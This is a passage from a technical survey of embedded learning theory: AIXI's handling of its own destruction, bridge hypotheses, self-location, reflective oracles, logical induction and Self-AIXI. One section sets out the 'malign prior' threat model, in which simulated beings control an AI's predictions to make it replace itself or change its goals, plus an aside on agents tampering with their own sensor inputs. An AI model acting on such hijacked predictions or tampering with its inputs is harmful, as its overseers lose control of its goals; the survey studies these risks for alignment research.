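Commenters on *The Problem with AIXI* looked for data that would separate those two programs. One imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places that share their data. Whenever someone destroys a machine, AIXI can no longer observe or act in that place. After a few such losses, a short rule covers them all and implies that losing every machine would leave AIXI with no observations and no influence. Another commenter asked why AIXI should care more about its machines than about helpful allies. The first replied that AIXI has fine control over the machines, and that it would be right to value a perfectly obedient ally just as highly. The example shows that AIXI could behave sensibly towards at least one kind of death. The first commenter conceded that AIXI might still mishandle other changes, such as someone cutting the cables between the machines.

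A related proposal puts several AIXI-tl agents in a room with mirrors and lets each read the others' inputs. When an anvil falls on one, the rest read garbage from it and might infer that the same would happen to them. An earlier comment had explained that this might fail because seeing a twin destroyed does not interrupt the survivor's own data and, by the size argument, no agent can fully model another. A rough model might be enough to make an agent avoid anvils, but nobody in the discussion proved that AIXI would arrive at one.

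Bensinger argued that a better design must be possible because humans do not drop anvils on their heads. Others doubted that humans are such a good example. One parent replied that without supervision, their children would long ago have killed or maimed themselves by that sort of mistake. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger agreed that a naturalized design may be necessary but not sufficient, and that an agent also needs plenty of representative data. He also conceded that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

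A commenter on Bensinger's earlier post thought Bensinger had conflated two problems. One is how to learn by trial and error when some errors are fatal. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, have long known about it, and the first AIXI papers avoided it by assuming that the learner can always recover. The commenter doubted that it has a general solution, because any learner needs either supervision or prior knowledge of what is deadly. The other problem is how to plan when actions can change the planner. The commenter considered this easier, because an agent can represent "this destroys me" as "this permanently ruins my ability to get reward". Bensinger agreed about destruction, but replied that an agent needs to know everything useful about the physical conditions its thinking depends on, not only what could kill it.

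The distinction makes the anvil weaker evidence against AIXI in particular, because an embedded learner with no experience of heavy objects might also drop one on itself. It does not affect the Heating Up game, where nothing is fatal to the agent and AIXI-tl fails because its hypotheses leave out the effects of its own thinking.

Bensinger's alternative is a prior over simple physical worlds, joined to the agent's experience by simple bridge hypotheses. Xia complains that nobody has shown mathematically that this would give better results than Solomonoff's prior. Bensinger calls the worry completely reasonable, but replies that AIXI would be just as flawed if his proposal failed.

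## Bridge hypotheses between experience and physics

Bensinger wants a learner to start from simple physical worlds, but the learner must also compare those worlds with its data, which takes a different form. A camera delivers colours, or bits that encode them, while a physical theory describes particles or fields. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger calls this a type error, a programmer's term for an operation on incompatible kinds of things, such as adding a number to a word. The learner needs a rule that links states of the modelled world to items in its data. A *bridge hypothesis* is such a rule, which the learner holds as an uncertain belief and can revise.

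### Cai's grid

Bensinger's example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which receives four patches of colour at a time and tries to predict the next four. It has received CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C stands for cyan, M for magenta and Y for yellow.

Cai assumes that the world is a 3 by 3 grid of white, black and grey tiles that change according to fixed laws. Each tile affects only the tiles directly above, below and beside it. Cai assumes it is the black tile in the centre, so it can sense only its four neighbours, and it supposes the patches show the south, west, north and east tiles in that order. Painting the tiles in its model cyan, magenta and yellow would not remove the type error, because a colour in the model would still be a different kind of thing from a colour in Cai's data.

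Hypothesis A has a simple bridge but complicated physics. Black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. In its physics, adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades, but a white tile with white on one side and grey on the opposite side turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B's only law is that adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades. (A grey tile with two white neighbours turns both of them grey.) B's bridge is the same as A's, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan.

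Working through the rules gives the history below. Cai and the bottom row stay black throughout, and every tile not mentioned is white.

| Moment | Colours in Cai's data | Grid under A | Grid under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | East grey | East grey |
| 2 | CYYY | Upper right grey | Upper right grey |
| 3 | CYCM | East grey, north black | East and north grey |
| 4 | CYYY | Upper right grey | Both upper corners grey |
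| 5 | Not yet received | East grey, north black | East, north and west grey |

At moment 3, the northern patch turns cyan. Under A, the tile has turned black. Under B, it has turned grey and only looks black. That grey then spreads to the upper left corner, which Cai cannot see, and from there to the west tile. For moment 5, A therefore predicts CYCM and B predicts CMCM. The bridges differ only in how a grey northern tile looks, yet the hypotheses predict different colours in the west.

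### Sharing complexity between physics and bridge

The next reading will rule out at least one of the hypotheses, but Cai has to predict it first, and its prediction depends on how it weighs the two kinds of complexity. Suppose A needs 40 bits for its physics and 6 for its bridge, while B needs 30 and 14. The totals are 46 bits for A and 44 for B, so a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit makes B four times as likely as A. Cai then gives magenta in the west a probability of 0.8. If the designers count every bridge bit double, the totals become 52 for A and 58 for B. A is now 64 times as likely as B, and the probability of magenta falls to about 0.015.

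Solomonoff's theory does not determine which count is right. It measures only the length of whole programs, and a universal machine with a built-in instruction for exceptions to colour rules would shorten the program for B. In Cai's case, a wrong choice leads to one bad prediction, but the consequences could be much worse if the agent had to act on it.

Bensinger describes two extremes in how heavily a learner penalizes complicated bridges. With almost no penalty, the learner could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of its atoms to some complex experience. The physics would be very simple, and the bridge would contain everything the learner had ever seen. If the penalty is too high for even slightly complicated bridges, the learner would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states. The bridge could then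 be the trivial rule that whatever exists is experienced. Either learner could account for all its past data.

### Bridges to the learner's own hardware

A learner also needs to know which physical thing is doing its thinking. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, and people had to use microscopes and open other people's skulls to learn that it processes information. An AI might have an easier time. If it looked at its own transistors and saw that each had either a positive or a negative voltage, it would only have to work out which voltage corresponded to a 1 in its data. It could also learn from internal data, such as a reading of how much memory it is using, which is evidence that the world contains a machine with at least that much memory.

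Designers could try to spare the AI this work by giving it *bridge axioms*, which are bridge rules it treats as certain. Bensinger objects that the designers are not certain of the final physics, and that the AI's certainty would not make their rules correct. The agent's hardware may also change, which could make a fixed rule wrong.

Suppose the axiom says that a positive voltage is a 1, and engineers then move the agent to a chip that uses the opposite convention. The agent's programs run as before, but whenever it inspects its own chip, it reads every 1 as a 0. If it had given the opposite rule a probability of one in a thousand, and that rule predicted each observation with certainty while the old rule gave it a probability of one half, the two rules would be equally probable after about ten observations. An agent that gave the opposite rule a probability of zero could never learn it.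 It would have to conclude that its microscope was faulty or invent strange physics, as AIXI-atomic invents a giant computer.

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025) reconstructs an argument from a talk by the blogger cube_flipper, which compared two ways of reading conscious experience off a complete physical model of the world. A *physicalist* bridge links experience to something physical in the brain, such as a pattern in the electromagnetic field. A *computationalist* bridge links it to the computation the brain carries out, so a perfect digital copy would have the same experience. The computationalist bridge first has to translate physics into a computation. For a program on an ordinary computer, this means describing how electrical parts form logic gates, how gates run machine code and how machine code runs the program. Each layer adds bits to the bridge's description, so a simplicity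 prior should favour the physicalist bridge.

The post leans toward rejecting the conclusion, because a short general definition of when a physical system carries out a computation would cover all the layers at once. But it concedes that nobody has found such a definition. Soares ran into the same gap when he tried to specify which programs embed a learner. A commenter pointed out that a mind that kept moving to new hardware would need a new physicalist rule each time. If each rule took 50 bits and a computationalist bridge took 200 bits once, the computationalist bridge would be shorter than the combined rules from the fifth kind of hardware on. The author replied that a physicalist would expect the experience itself to change with the hardware, or would say that the subject was wrong to think it had stayed the same.

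This dispute matters less for a learner that only has to predict its data. Engineers can check whether a program receives the same bits on a new chip, whatever they think about consciousness. But the comparison of lengths still applies, because a bridge hypothesis that identifies the bits with one chip's voltages may be short but useless for the next chip.

### The case for doing without bridges

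Bensinger finds bridge hypotheses awkward. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), he worries that designers would have to draw a permanent line between two kinds of belief and might penalize one kind too heavily. They would also have to hope that the agent could quickly correct its mistakes about what its data will be like after, say, its visual system is extended. The idea that an agent can never reduce its sensations to physics also sounds like the dualism that naturalized induction is supposed to remove. If the agent is purely physical and comes to understand itself completely, its beliefs should match the world, with no separate category for experience.

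Bensinger's answer is "Yes and no." An agent can stop believing that sensations and matter are fundamentally different and still find it useful to represent them differently. A learner needs one process that delivers new information and another that stores expectations. Without the first, Cai could not correct its picture of the grid, and without the second, it would see colours but expect nothing. If the two processes were not linked, it would collect data but never use them. Bensinger does not rule out a design that merges them, but he doesn't know what it would look like.

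One could also write each of Cai's hypotheses as a program that prints colours, as Solomonoff induction does. The agent would then need no separate bridge, but the program would still need instructions for getting from tiles to colours, and these would still add to its length. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* likewise says that the best program might mix everything together to compress better, but that the parts would probably still be there in some sense if one took its code apart.

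Mixing physics and bridge hypotheses causes a problem, which Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician and research associate at MIRI, illustrated in an interview with Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI considers the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss this, because describing one particular towel on one particular camera in terms of particles takes a huge number of bits. But if the AI states its hypotheses in terms of its data, "all pixels are black" is a very short description, and the absurd law takes only a few more bits to state than ordinary physics. A prior that required the laws of physics to be stated without reference to the AI's data would avoid this, which is a good reason to keep physics and bridge hypotheses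 separate.

Bensinger knew of one framework that might avoid bridges altogether. In updateless decision theory, an agent chooses in advance how to respond to every possible observation, instead of updating its beliefs when it observes something. A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* explained how this might work. The agent has a complete description of its own program and a prior over programs that could be the world. It tries to prove statements of the form "if my program responds to inputs in this way, the world will turn out like that". If the world contains a computer that runs the agent, proving such a statement requires discovering that certain events in the computer correspond to the agent's inputs and outputs. A programmer therefore doesn't have to tell the agent where its transistors are.

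Another commenter had objected that the theory represents the world as already divided into an agent and an environment. The first commenter denied this but admitted that nobody knows how to state the agent's goal at the basic level of reality. The first commenter also admitted that a goal about the output of a built-in perception module would give the agent a reason to tamper with the module's inputs. So even if this approach removes the need for a bridge hypothesis, the designers still have to solve ontology identification.

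### Finding the learner in the world

To make a prediction, the learner has to know where it is, in addition to the laws of physics and a colour rule. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* therefore divides a hypothesis into three parts: a physical model, a bridge that specifies what a given region of space and time experiences, and a pointer to the learner's own region. Cai's pointer is short because its grid has only nine tiles. Picking out one of a billion places takes about 30 bits, unless a special feature makes the place easier to describe.

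Nobody has measured how many bits it takes to specify a realistic bridge hypothesis, but Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, think it probably takes more than the laws of physics do. Kosoy sees this as a warning, because a learner that can only compare theories with bridges attached has no simple theory to prefer. Scientists prefer simple theories because such theories have worked. She proposes instead that the agent search each possible world for a place where its own program is running and expect the inputs the program receives there.

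Such a search may find more than one place. Suppose ten identical computers run the same program and have received the same data so far. Nine are about to receive a red image, and the tenth a green one. The program may have a complete physical description of all ten and still be unable to predict which colour it will receive. Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* presents a similar puzzle as a conversation between a doctor and a patient who has paid a company to run a simulation of him later. The doctor insists that the patient knows everything that will happen and so has nothing to be uncertain about, but the patient still wants to know what he should expect to experience.

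A simplicity prior does give an answer. Each of the ten places has its own pointer, and so its own hypothesis. If the pointers are equally long, the probability of red is 0.9. But suppose the tenth computer stands next to a landmark, which makes its pointer 3 bits shorter. Its hypothesis has 8 times the weight of each other hypothesis, and the probability of red drops to 9/17, or about 0.53. The landmark has no effect on the computers, so it is hard to see why it should change the probability so much.

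Counting copies also has strange consequences. A commenter on Bensinger's post asked what should happen to an agent's probabilities if it is copied only when it wins a lottery. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and arranges to have 1,000 copies made if it wins. If every copy counts equally, the agent should put the chance of finding itself a winner at about one in a thousand, even though the odds of the draw are still one in a million.

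Kosoy rejects counting because she thinks the number of copies is not well defined. Two servers in different rooms may seem to be two copies of an AI. She asks whether the same is true of two servers side by side, or of one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. If the second calculation makes another copy, thicker wires might too. In her theory, a world that runs an agent ten times with the same inputs counts no more than a world that runs it once. This removes the lottery trick, but it means the nine red images count no more than the single green one, which many people would find hard to accept.

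Linking a learner today to the same learner tomorrow raises the same difficulty. Another commenter suggested that a person's belief in personal continuity is part of their bridge hypothesis, because it determines whose future experiences they predict as their own. If an AI can be copied, paused and moved, its past data may not settle which future experiences it should predict as its own. Bensinger wrote in 2014 that knowledge of one's own place in the world did not seem to be a solved problem.

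### Simulators who control the predictions

Long bridges and pointers may also leave a learner open to manipulation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that intelligent beings inside some of the programs used in Solomonoff induction could take control of its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) applies the argument to predicting what a person will type next. One program could simulate our universe from its beginning and then find the keyboard. The laws of physics may be short, but the instructions for finding the keyboard are long. Another program could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and write down what the person types. This program could be shorter than the first if the other universe has simple laws and its inhabitants put their output where it is easy to find.

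Kosoy explains the simulation hypothesis's advantage in terms of bridge rules. The honest hypothesis needs a long rule to get from quantum fields to the pixels of a particular camera. The simulators can choose their own output channel, so they could write the pixels into something like the spins of certain electrons, which a short rule can pick out. If this saves 100 bits, the simulation hypothesis starts out $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times as probable as the honest one.

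The simulators would then predict accurately until the AI faced a decision that mattered to the simulators. They could then predict that something wonderful will follow if the AI replaces itself with certain new software, and something terrible if it does not. The next observation would refute this false prediction, but by then the AI would have replaced itself. The simulators could also predict that certain other actions would lead to disaster. The AI would then never take those actions, so no observation would test the predictions.

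Xu argues that a program that is accurate for years and then lies need not be much longer than one that stays accurate. A rule for stopping made AIXI's programs longer, but this program contains no instruction to lie. It contains only the laws of a universe, and the lie follows from what the inhabitants want. He guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe with such inhabitants, starting from something like Conway's Game of Life, a grid world with very simple rules. Singling out one important decision in our world might take a million bytes, so the extra universe would add little. These figures are guesses, and the argument depends heavily on them.

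A more technical objection, in a review published with Xu's post, is that under Solomonoff's guarantee the simulators can't keep lying without losing their influence once there is enough data. The reviewer noted that the guarantee fails when the world depends on the learner's own predictions, as it does for any agent that acts. A reply added that simulators could tell the truth wherever someone checks the answer and lie only about important decisions that provide no feedback, but it called the problem unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.

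The blogger nostalgebraist raised another difficulty in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable program can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. Strictly speaking, they cannot look for universes where it guides decisions. A rough idea of what such a learner would believe might be enough for them to influence it, but it is unclear how accurate that idea would have to be, and the learner would immediately discard any simulation that got its observations wrong.

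Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the argument more seriously because Solomonoff induction does not assume that it runs on a computer. Under its prior, the data could just as well come from a dust cloud or the inside of a star, so a hypothesis without simulators needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot. If simulators target only decision makers, that choice already supplies part of the description. Wyeth had first thought that there was no attack, because if an ideal learner concludes that it is in a simulation, perhaps people should too.

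Wyeth quotes Wei Dai's argument that a civilization could run a trillion simulations of our planet, each with about as much weight as the real one. But in the standard form of the theory, the weights of all possible pointers into one world add up to at most 1. If the two worlds are otherwise equally simple, the length of the real planet's pointer therefore limits the simulations' combined advantage. A 60-bit pointer limits it to a factor of $2^{60}$, however many simulations there are. This is still a large advantage, but the important quantity is the length of the honest hypothesis's pointer and bridge.

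Wyeth also says the simulators' universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, and its inhabitants would need vast computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. A hypothesis that includes them would also lose probability each time they intervened and its predictions failed to match the real data. He concludes that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

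In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy argues that the threat is more general, affecting any powerful learner that prefers simple hypotheses, states them in terms of its own data and can reason about which universes contain simulators. Removing the bridge rules would remove the simulators' enormous advantage, since they would have no better explanation of the laws of physics than the true hypothesis. Her critic in the comments agreed that this removes one of their advantages but did not agree that it solves the problem. Designers could have an AI act only when hypotheses with nearly all of its probability support the same plan, but this works only if the honest hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the malign ones.

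*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes an attack that could work even on a naturalized learner. Aliens build real planets that resemble Earth and fill them with learners that receive the same data as ours. If there are enough of these "zoos", most learners with our data live in one, and the aliens control what those learners see next. Kosoy's refusal to count copies might remove the advantage of building many zoos. Designers could also give more weight to learners whose decisions affect more of the universe, but they would need to know in advance which parts of the universe matter, and the aliens could exploit any mistake.

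Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that a more general argument about simulations leads to the same worry without relying on Solomonoff induction. If he is right, better bridge hypotheses would reduce the danger but not remove it, and much would depend on how an agent acts when it suspects it is in a simulation. A commenter on the zoo proposal argued that an agent that cares about the results of its actions should behave as though it were on the real Earth, where its choices have the largest effects. This argument works only if the agent already has the right utility function. If it is still learning that function by watching a human teacher, whoever controls its predictions about the teacher can also change its goal.

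## Mathematical models of an embedded learner

Soares and Bensinger described what a theory of embedded learning would have to explain, but neither supplied one. Other researchers have proposed mathematical models that keep part of Solomonoff's and Hutter's theory and change the rest. Realizability is the hardest part to keep, because a world that contains the learner is too big to be on the learner's list of hypotheses. Some models enlarge the list until it contains the learner, while others are designed to give guarantees that hold even if no hypothesis is completely true.

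### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the separation between agent and environment in two steps. In the first, the environment contains the agent's code and memory. On each turn, the agent proposes an action and a new version of its own program, and the environment determines which program it will have next. The environment can therefore repair, alter or erase the agent. For any agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can do as well as all others in every environment.

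In this first version, a separate machine with unlimited power still runs the agent's program. In the second version, the environment runs it too. Actions and observations then disappear from the theory, because both are just changes in the environment's state. Let $\pi_t$ be the bits that make up the agent at time $t$, and let $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ be the probability that the environment produces them, given what came before. With a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 and weights $\gamma_t$ that add up to 1 over time, the value of a history is

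$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})].$$

The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest $V(\pi_1)$ among programs up to a fixed length. The length limit represents the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. They choose only this initial program, and the environment determines everything that follows.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid world like the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. Suppose one program sits still, and its heart survives each step with probability 0.9, for an expected 9 steps. Another program builds a shield. Building it destroys the program's own heart 30 per cent of the time, but a heart behind the shield survives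 each step with probability 0.98. The second program is better because its expected survival is 0.7 × 49, or about 34 steps.

This model can express the Heating Up game, which the Legg-Hutter measure cannot. If $\rho$ describes the agent's processor and the thermometer in the box, a program that overheats the processor loses the prizes and gets a low value. The designers also don't need a theory of how an agent should reason about itself, because they compare programs by their results, and the best program may or may not reason about itself.

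But the model leaves out learning. Everything anyone knows about the world has to go into $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that people know very little about it. Bill Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that they give no formula for calculating $\rho$, because they make no assumption about what the agent observes. Soares's questions about which worlds to consider and how to weigh them therefore remain unanswered. Wyeth and Hutter write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can be useful.

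*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives a later, more specific model. The environment is a universal computer whose state changes simulate the agent. The same computer is the reference machine for measuring the complexity of the agent's behaviour, so theorists do not have to choose one arbitrarily.

### Reflective oracles

Another approach keeps AIXI's design and enlarges its list of hypotheses. Game theorists had already studied a similar problem with several players. A player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they assign nonzero probability to what the other players will actually do. This is realizability applied to other agents, and it is difficult to achieve when every player chooses the best response to its beliefs.

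*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other cooperates until a certain round, or until its opponent defects, and defects from then on. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the possible rounds, its best response is another policy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. If the players also consider the policy of copying the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the policies they consider.

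Two AIXI agents that meet have the same problem, since neither is computable. Giving them an ordinary oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, does not help. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that an oracle makes it possible to define more hypotheses, but the best predictor for the larger set requires a stronger oracle, and so on without end.

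*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this regress with an oracle that answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a machine $T$, given an input $x$, prints a 1 with a probability above some number $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above $p$, and no if the probability of a 0 is above $1-p$. Otherwise, it may answer at random. Suppose a machine prints a 1 with a probability of 0.5, prints a 0 with a probability of 0.3, and otherwise runs forever without printing anything. The oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 0.5 and no for every $p$ above 0.7. For $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7, it may give either answer.

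The oracle avoids a paradox by answering some queries at random. A machine could query the oracle about whether the machine is more likely than not to print a 1, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers yes with probability $r$, the machine prints a 1 with probability $1-r$. If $r < 1/2$, a 1 is the more likely output, so the oracle should have answered yes with certainty. If $r > 1/2$, it should have answered no with certainty. Only $r = 1/2$ is consistent.

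The oracle also divides the probability that a machine never prints anything between the outputs 0 and 1. In the example above, it may split the missing 0.2 in any way that keeps its answers consistent. Each machine's probabilities for the next bit then sum to 1, and a mixture of all such machines is a machine of the same kind. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used this result in 2015 to define *reflective AIXI*, which considers environments that may contain agents like itself.

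Leike and colleagues brought this somewhat closer to real computers by proving that a reflective oracle can be *limit computable*. This means that a program can produce successive guesses that approach the correct value of each answer, although nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Their program goes through the possible questions in order. At stage $k$, it has provisional answers to the first $k$ questions and checks them by running each machine for $k$ steps. If an answer is inconsistent, the program goes back and tries another. Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody has proved as good a result for AIXI.

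A reflective oracle cannot determine for every program whether it will halt. If it could, a machine could use it to compute the answers of a limit-computable reflective oracle in finite time. The machine could then compute that oracle's answer about the machine itself, instead of asking for it, and do the opposite. Because the machine would be deterministic, the oracle could not consistently give a random answer.

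The policies in Leike and colleagues' class include every computable policy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the class. An agent can therefore have a grain of truth about opponents as clever as itself, but this is not enough to make it act well in an unknown environment. An agent that maximizes expected reward may never try an action it believes could do permanent damage, and so never find out that the action is harmless. Leike and colleagues get a better result using *Thompson sampling*, where an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this converge to a state where none could gain more than a small amount by changing its policy. The proof does not show that they avoid permanent damage while experimenting.

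Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. The agent's own behaviour is within its class of hypotheses, which restores realizability. They consider its unlimited computing power a serious limitation, because it is unclear how such an agent would reason about improving itself. The agent also cannot represent the Heating Up game, because consulting its oracle takes no time and produces no heat. It still needs its designers to provide fixed channels for its actions and observations.

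### Logical induction

Reflective AIXI does not need logical uncertainty, because it can query its oracle about what a large program will print. For reasoners with limited time, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) develops a theory of logical uncertainty that treats probabilities as prices in a market.

Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true. Every day, a separate program proves more theorems, and the reasoner sets prices, which are its probabilities. Traders buy and sell shares based on these prices. A trader can be any program whose running time grows no faster than a power of the number of days, provided that small changes in prices cause only small changes in its orders.

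Before all the proofs are known, a trader's shares have a possible value for each way of assigning true or false to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses across these assignments are limited but its possible gains are not. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose a new sentence appears every day, and each is true but takes years to prove. If the prices stay at 60 cents, a trader can repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof, and collect 1 dollar, making 40 cents each time and never risking more than 60. To prevent this, the first-day prices of successive sentences have to approach 1 dollar, long before those sentences are proved. If a pattern is too difficult for any trader to notice, the prices reflect frequencies instead. For a distant digit of π that nobody has time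 to calculate, each of the ten possible values should cost about 10 cents, assuming no trader can find a pattern in the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that finds such prices. It limits how much each trader can lose, combines a growing number of traders into one large trader, and finds prices at which that trader cannot make a significant profit. Such prices always exist because orders change continuously with prices. This continuity also lets the algorithm price sentences that refer to their own price. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. A lower price would make it true and attract buyers, while a higher price would make it false and attract sellers. The price therefore approaches 50 cents, much as the reflective oracle has to toss a coin.

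A logical inductor does not need a complete and correct theory on its list. If it assigns too low a probability to a certain type of sentence, a trader that detects only that mistake will correct it. This is a real advance on the problem of realizability. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern the long run, with no useful limit on how long the reasoner may stay wrong. The theory also covers only part of naturalized induction. It does not explain how to choose actions, which physical worlds to consider, or how a camera image relates to any of them.

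### Self-AIXI

AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action on every future turn. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe it as an agent with two separate sets of beliefs. One is a mixture $\xi$ of possible environments, and the other is a mixture $\zeta$ of policies that the agent might be following. After a history $h$, it chooses

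$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h,a),$$

where $Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it does $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

This agent tries to improve only its next action, but its planning can extend further ahead over time. Once $\zeta$ has learned to predict that the agent will always make the best choice one step ahead, choosing the best next action given those predictions is like planning two steps ahead. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI.

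Catt and colleagues needed assumptions to rule out cases like the following. An agent chooses between two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the game. The right button gives no reward but leads to a second choice, between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. If the agent expects to choose the 1 only 20 per cent of the time, it values the right button at 0.2 and presses left. It would actually choose the 1 every time, but it never reaches the second choice, where it could learn this. Catt and colleagues assume, roughly, that the self-model is not much further from the best policy after an unusual action than after an expected one. Meulemans and colleagues show that mixtures like Solomonoff's do not satisfy this condition.

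The proof also requires that $\zeta$ include the agent's actual policy, and Catt and colleagues did not construct a class for which this is true. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor constructed one using reflective oracles in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), and Meulemans and colleagues independently obtained a similar result.

Self-prediction partly answers one of Bensinger's complaints. AIXI cannot predict that a faulty memory chip will make it choose badly, but Self-AIXI could predict this if its past actions suggested such a policy. However, Self-AIXI still models itself as separate from the world. It updates its beliefs about its policy only when it acts, and its beliefs about the environment only when it observes something, so seeing the same chip fail in an identical robot would not change its beliefs about its own policy.

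### Joint AIXI and the agent that echoes

The most direct way to include an agent in its own world-model is to have a single Solomonoff inductor predict both its actions and its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. Researchers had usually assumed that this design would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to determine exactly when it does.

Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ now predicts what the agent will do as well as what it will observe. After a history $h$, the agent considers an action $a$ and asks what observation and reward $e$ would follow. Its prediction is

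$$\xi^U(e \mid h a) = \sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e \mid ha), \qquad w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the initial weight of the hypothesis, and $\xi_U(ha)$ is the probability the whole mixture assigns to the history followed by $a$. (Wyeth and Hutter's printed definition of $w_i(ha)$ omits the initial weight, but the preceding line of their derivation includes it.) The weight of a hypothesis depends on $\nu_i(ha)$, so a hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the action the agent is considering.

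An agent might start with two equally weighted hypotheses. Under the first, it will press the left button with probability 0.9, and either button gives a reward of 1. Under the second, it will press left with probability 0.1, and either button gives a reward of 0. When joint AIXI considers pressing left, it gives the first hypothesis a weight of 0.9, so it expects a reward of 0.9. When it considers pressing right, it gives the first hypothesis a weight of 0.1, so it expects 0.1. It therefore presses left, although the choice of button doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. Ordinary AIXI would keep the weights equal and value both buttons at 0.5.

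It makes some sense for joint AIXI to treat its own actions as evidence about the world, because the actions of an agent that is part of the world are events in it. (Whether an agent should choose actions for their value as evidence is a question for decision theory.) But joint AIXI chooses its actions by a calculation that none of the programs it considers as hypotheses can carry out, so realizability fails. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what happens if its actions are as unhelpful as possible.

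In one example, the environment echoes each action, so the agent gets a reward of 1 for outputting a 1 and a reward of 0 for outputting a 0. A person would notice the pattern in a few turns, but for at least one sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole series of rewards, given those actions, goes to zero. This follows from a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which shows that Solomonoff induction can fail on a sequence where every second bit repeats the one before. The probability it assigns to the repeated bit is infinitely often below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, then after 100 such occasions the probability of the whole series is at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003.

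AIXI cannot fail this way, because its actions never reduce the weight of the program that echoes them. If that program is 5 bits long, AIXI gives the true series of rewards a probability of at least 1/32, whatever actions it takes.

Solomonoff's probabilities for a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing at some point. The usual correction, *normalization*, divides each probability by their sum. If the mixture gives 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.001 to the wrong one, normalization raises the first to about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this correction, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the interaction continues forever. The uncorrected agent's mistake in the echo environment is therefore that it continues to assign probability to the possibility that nothing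 more will come, rather than that it expects the wrong reward.

The correction guarantees correct predictions eventually but puts no limit on the total error before then, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance. They also discuss another mixture, which updates its weight on each hypothesis only according to how well that hypothesis predicted observations given the actions. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of observations at least as much probability as either AIXI or joint AIXI does. They find it "rather fascinating" but do not develop it into a full theory.

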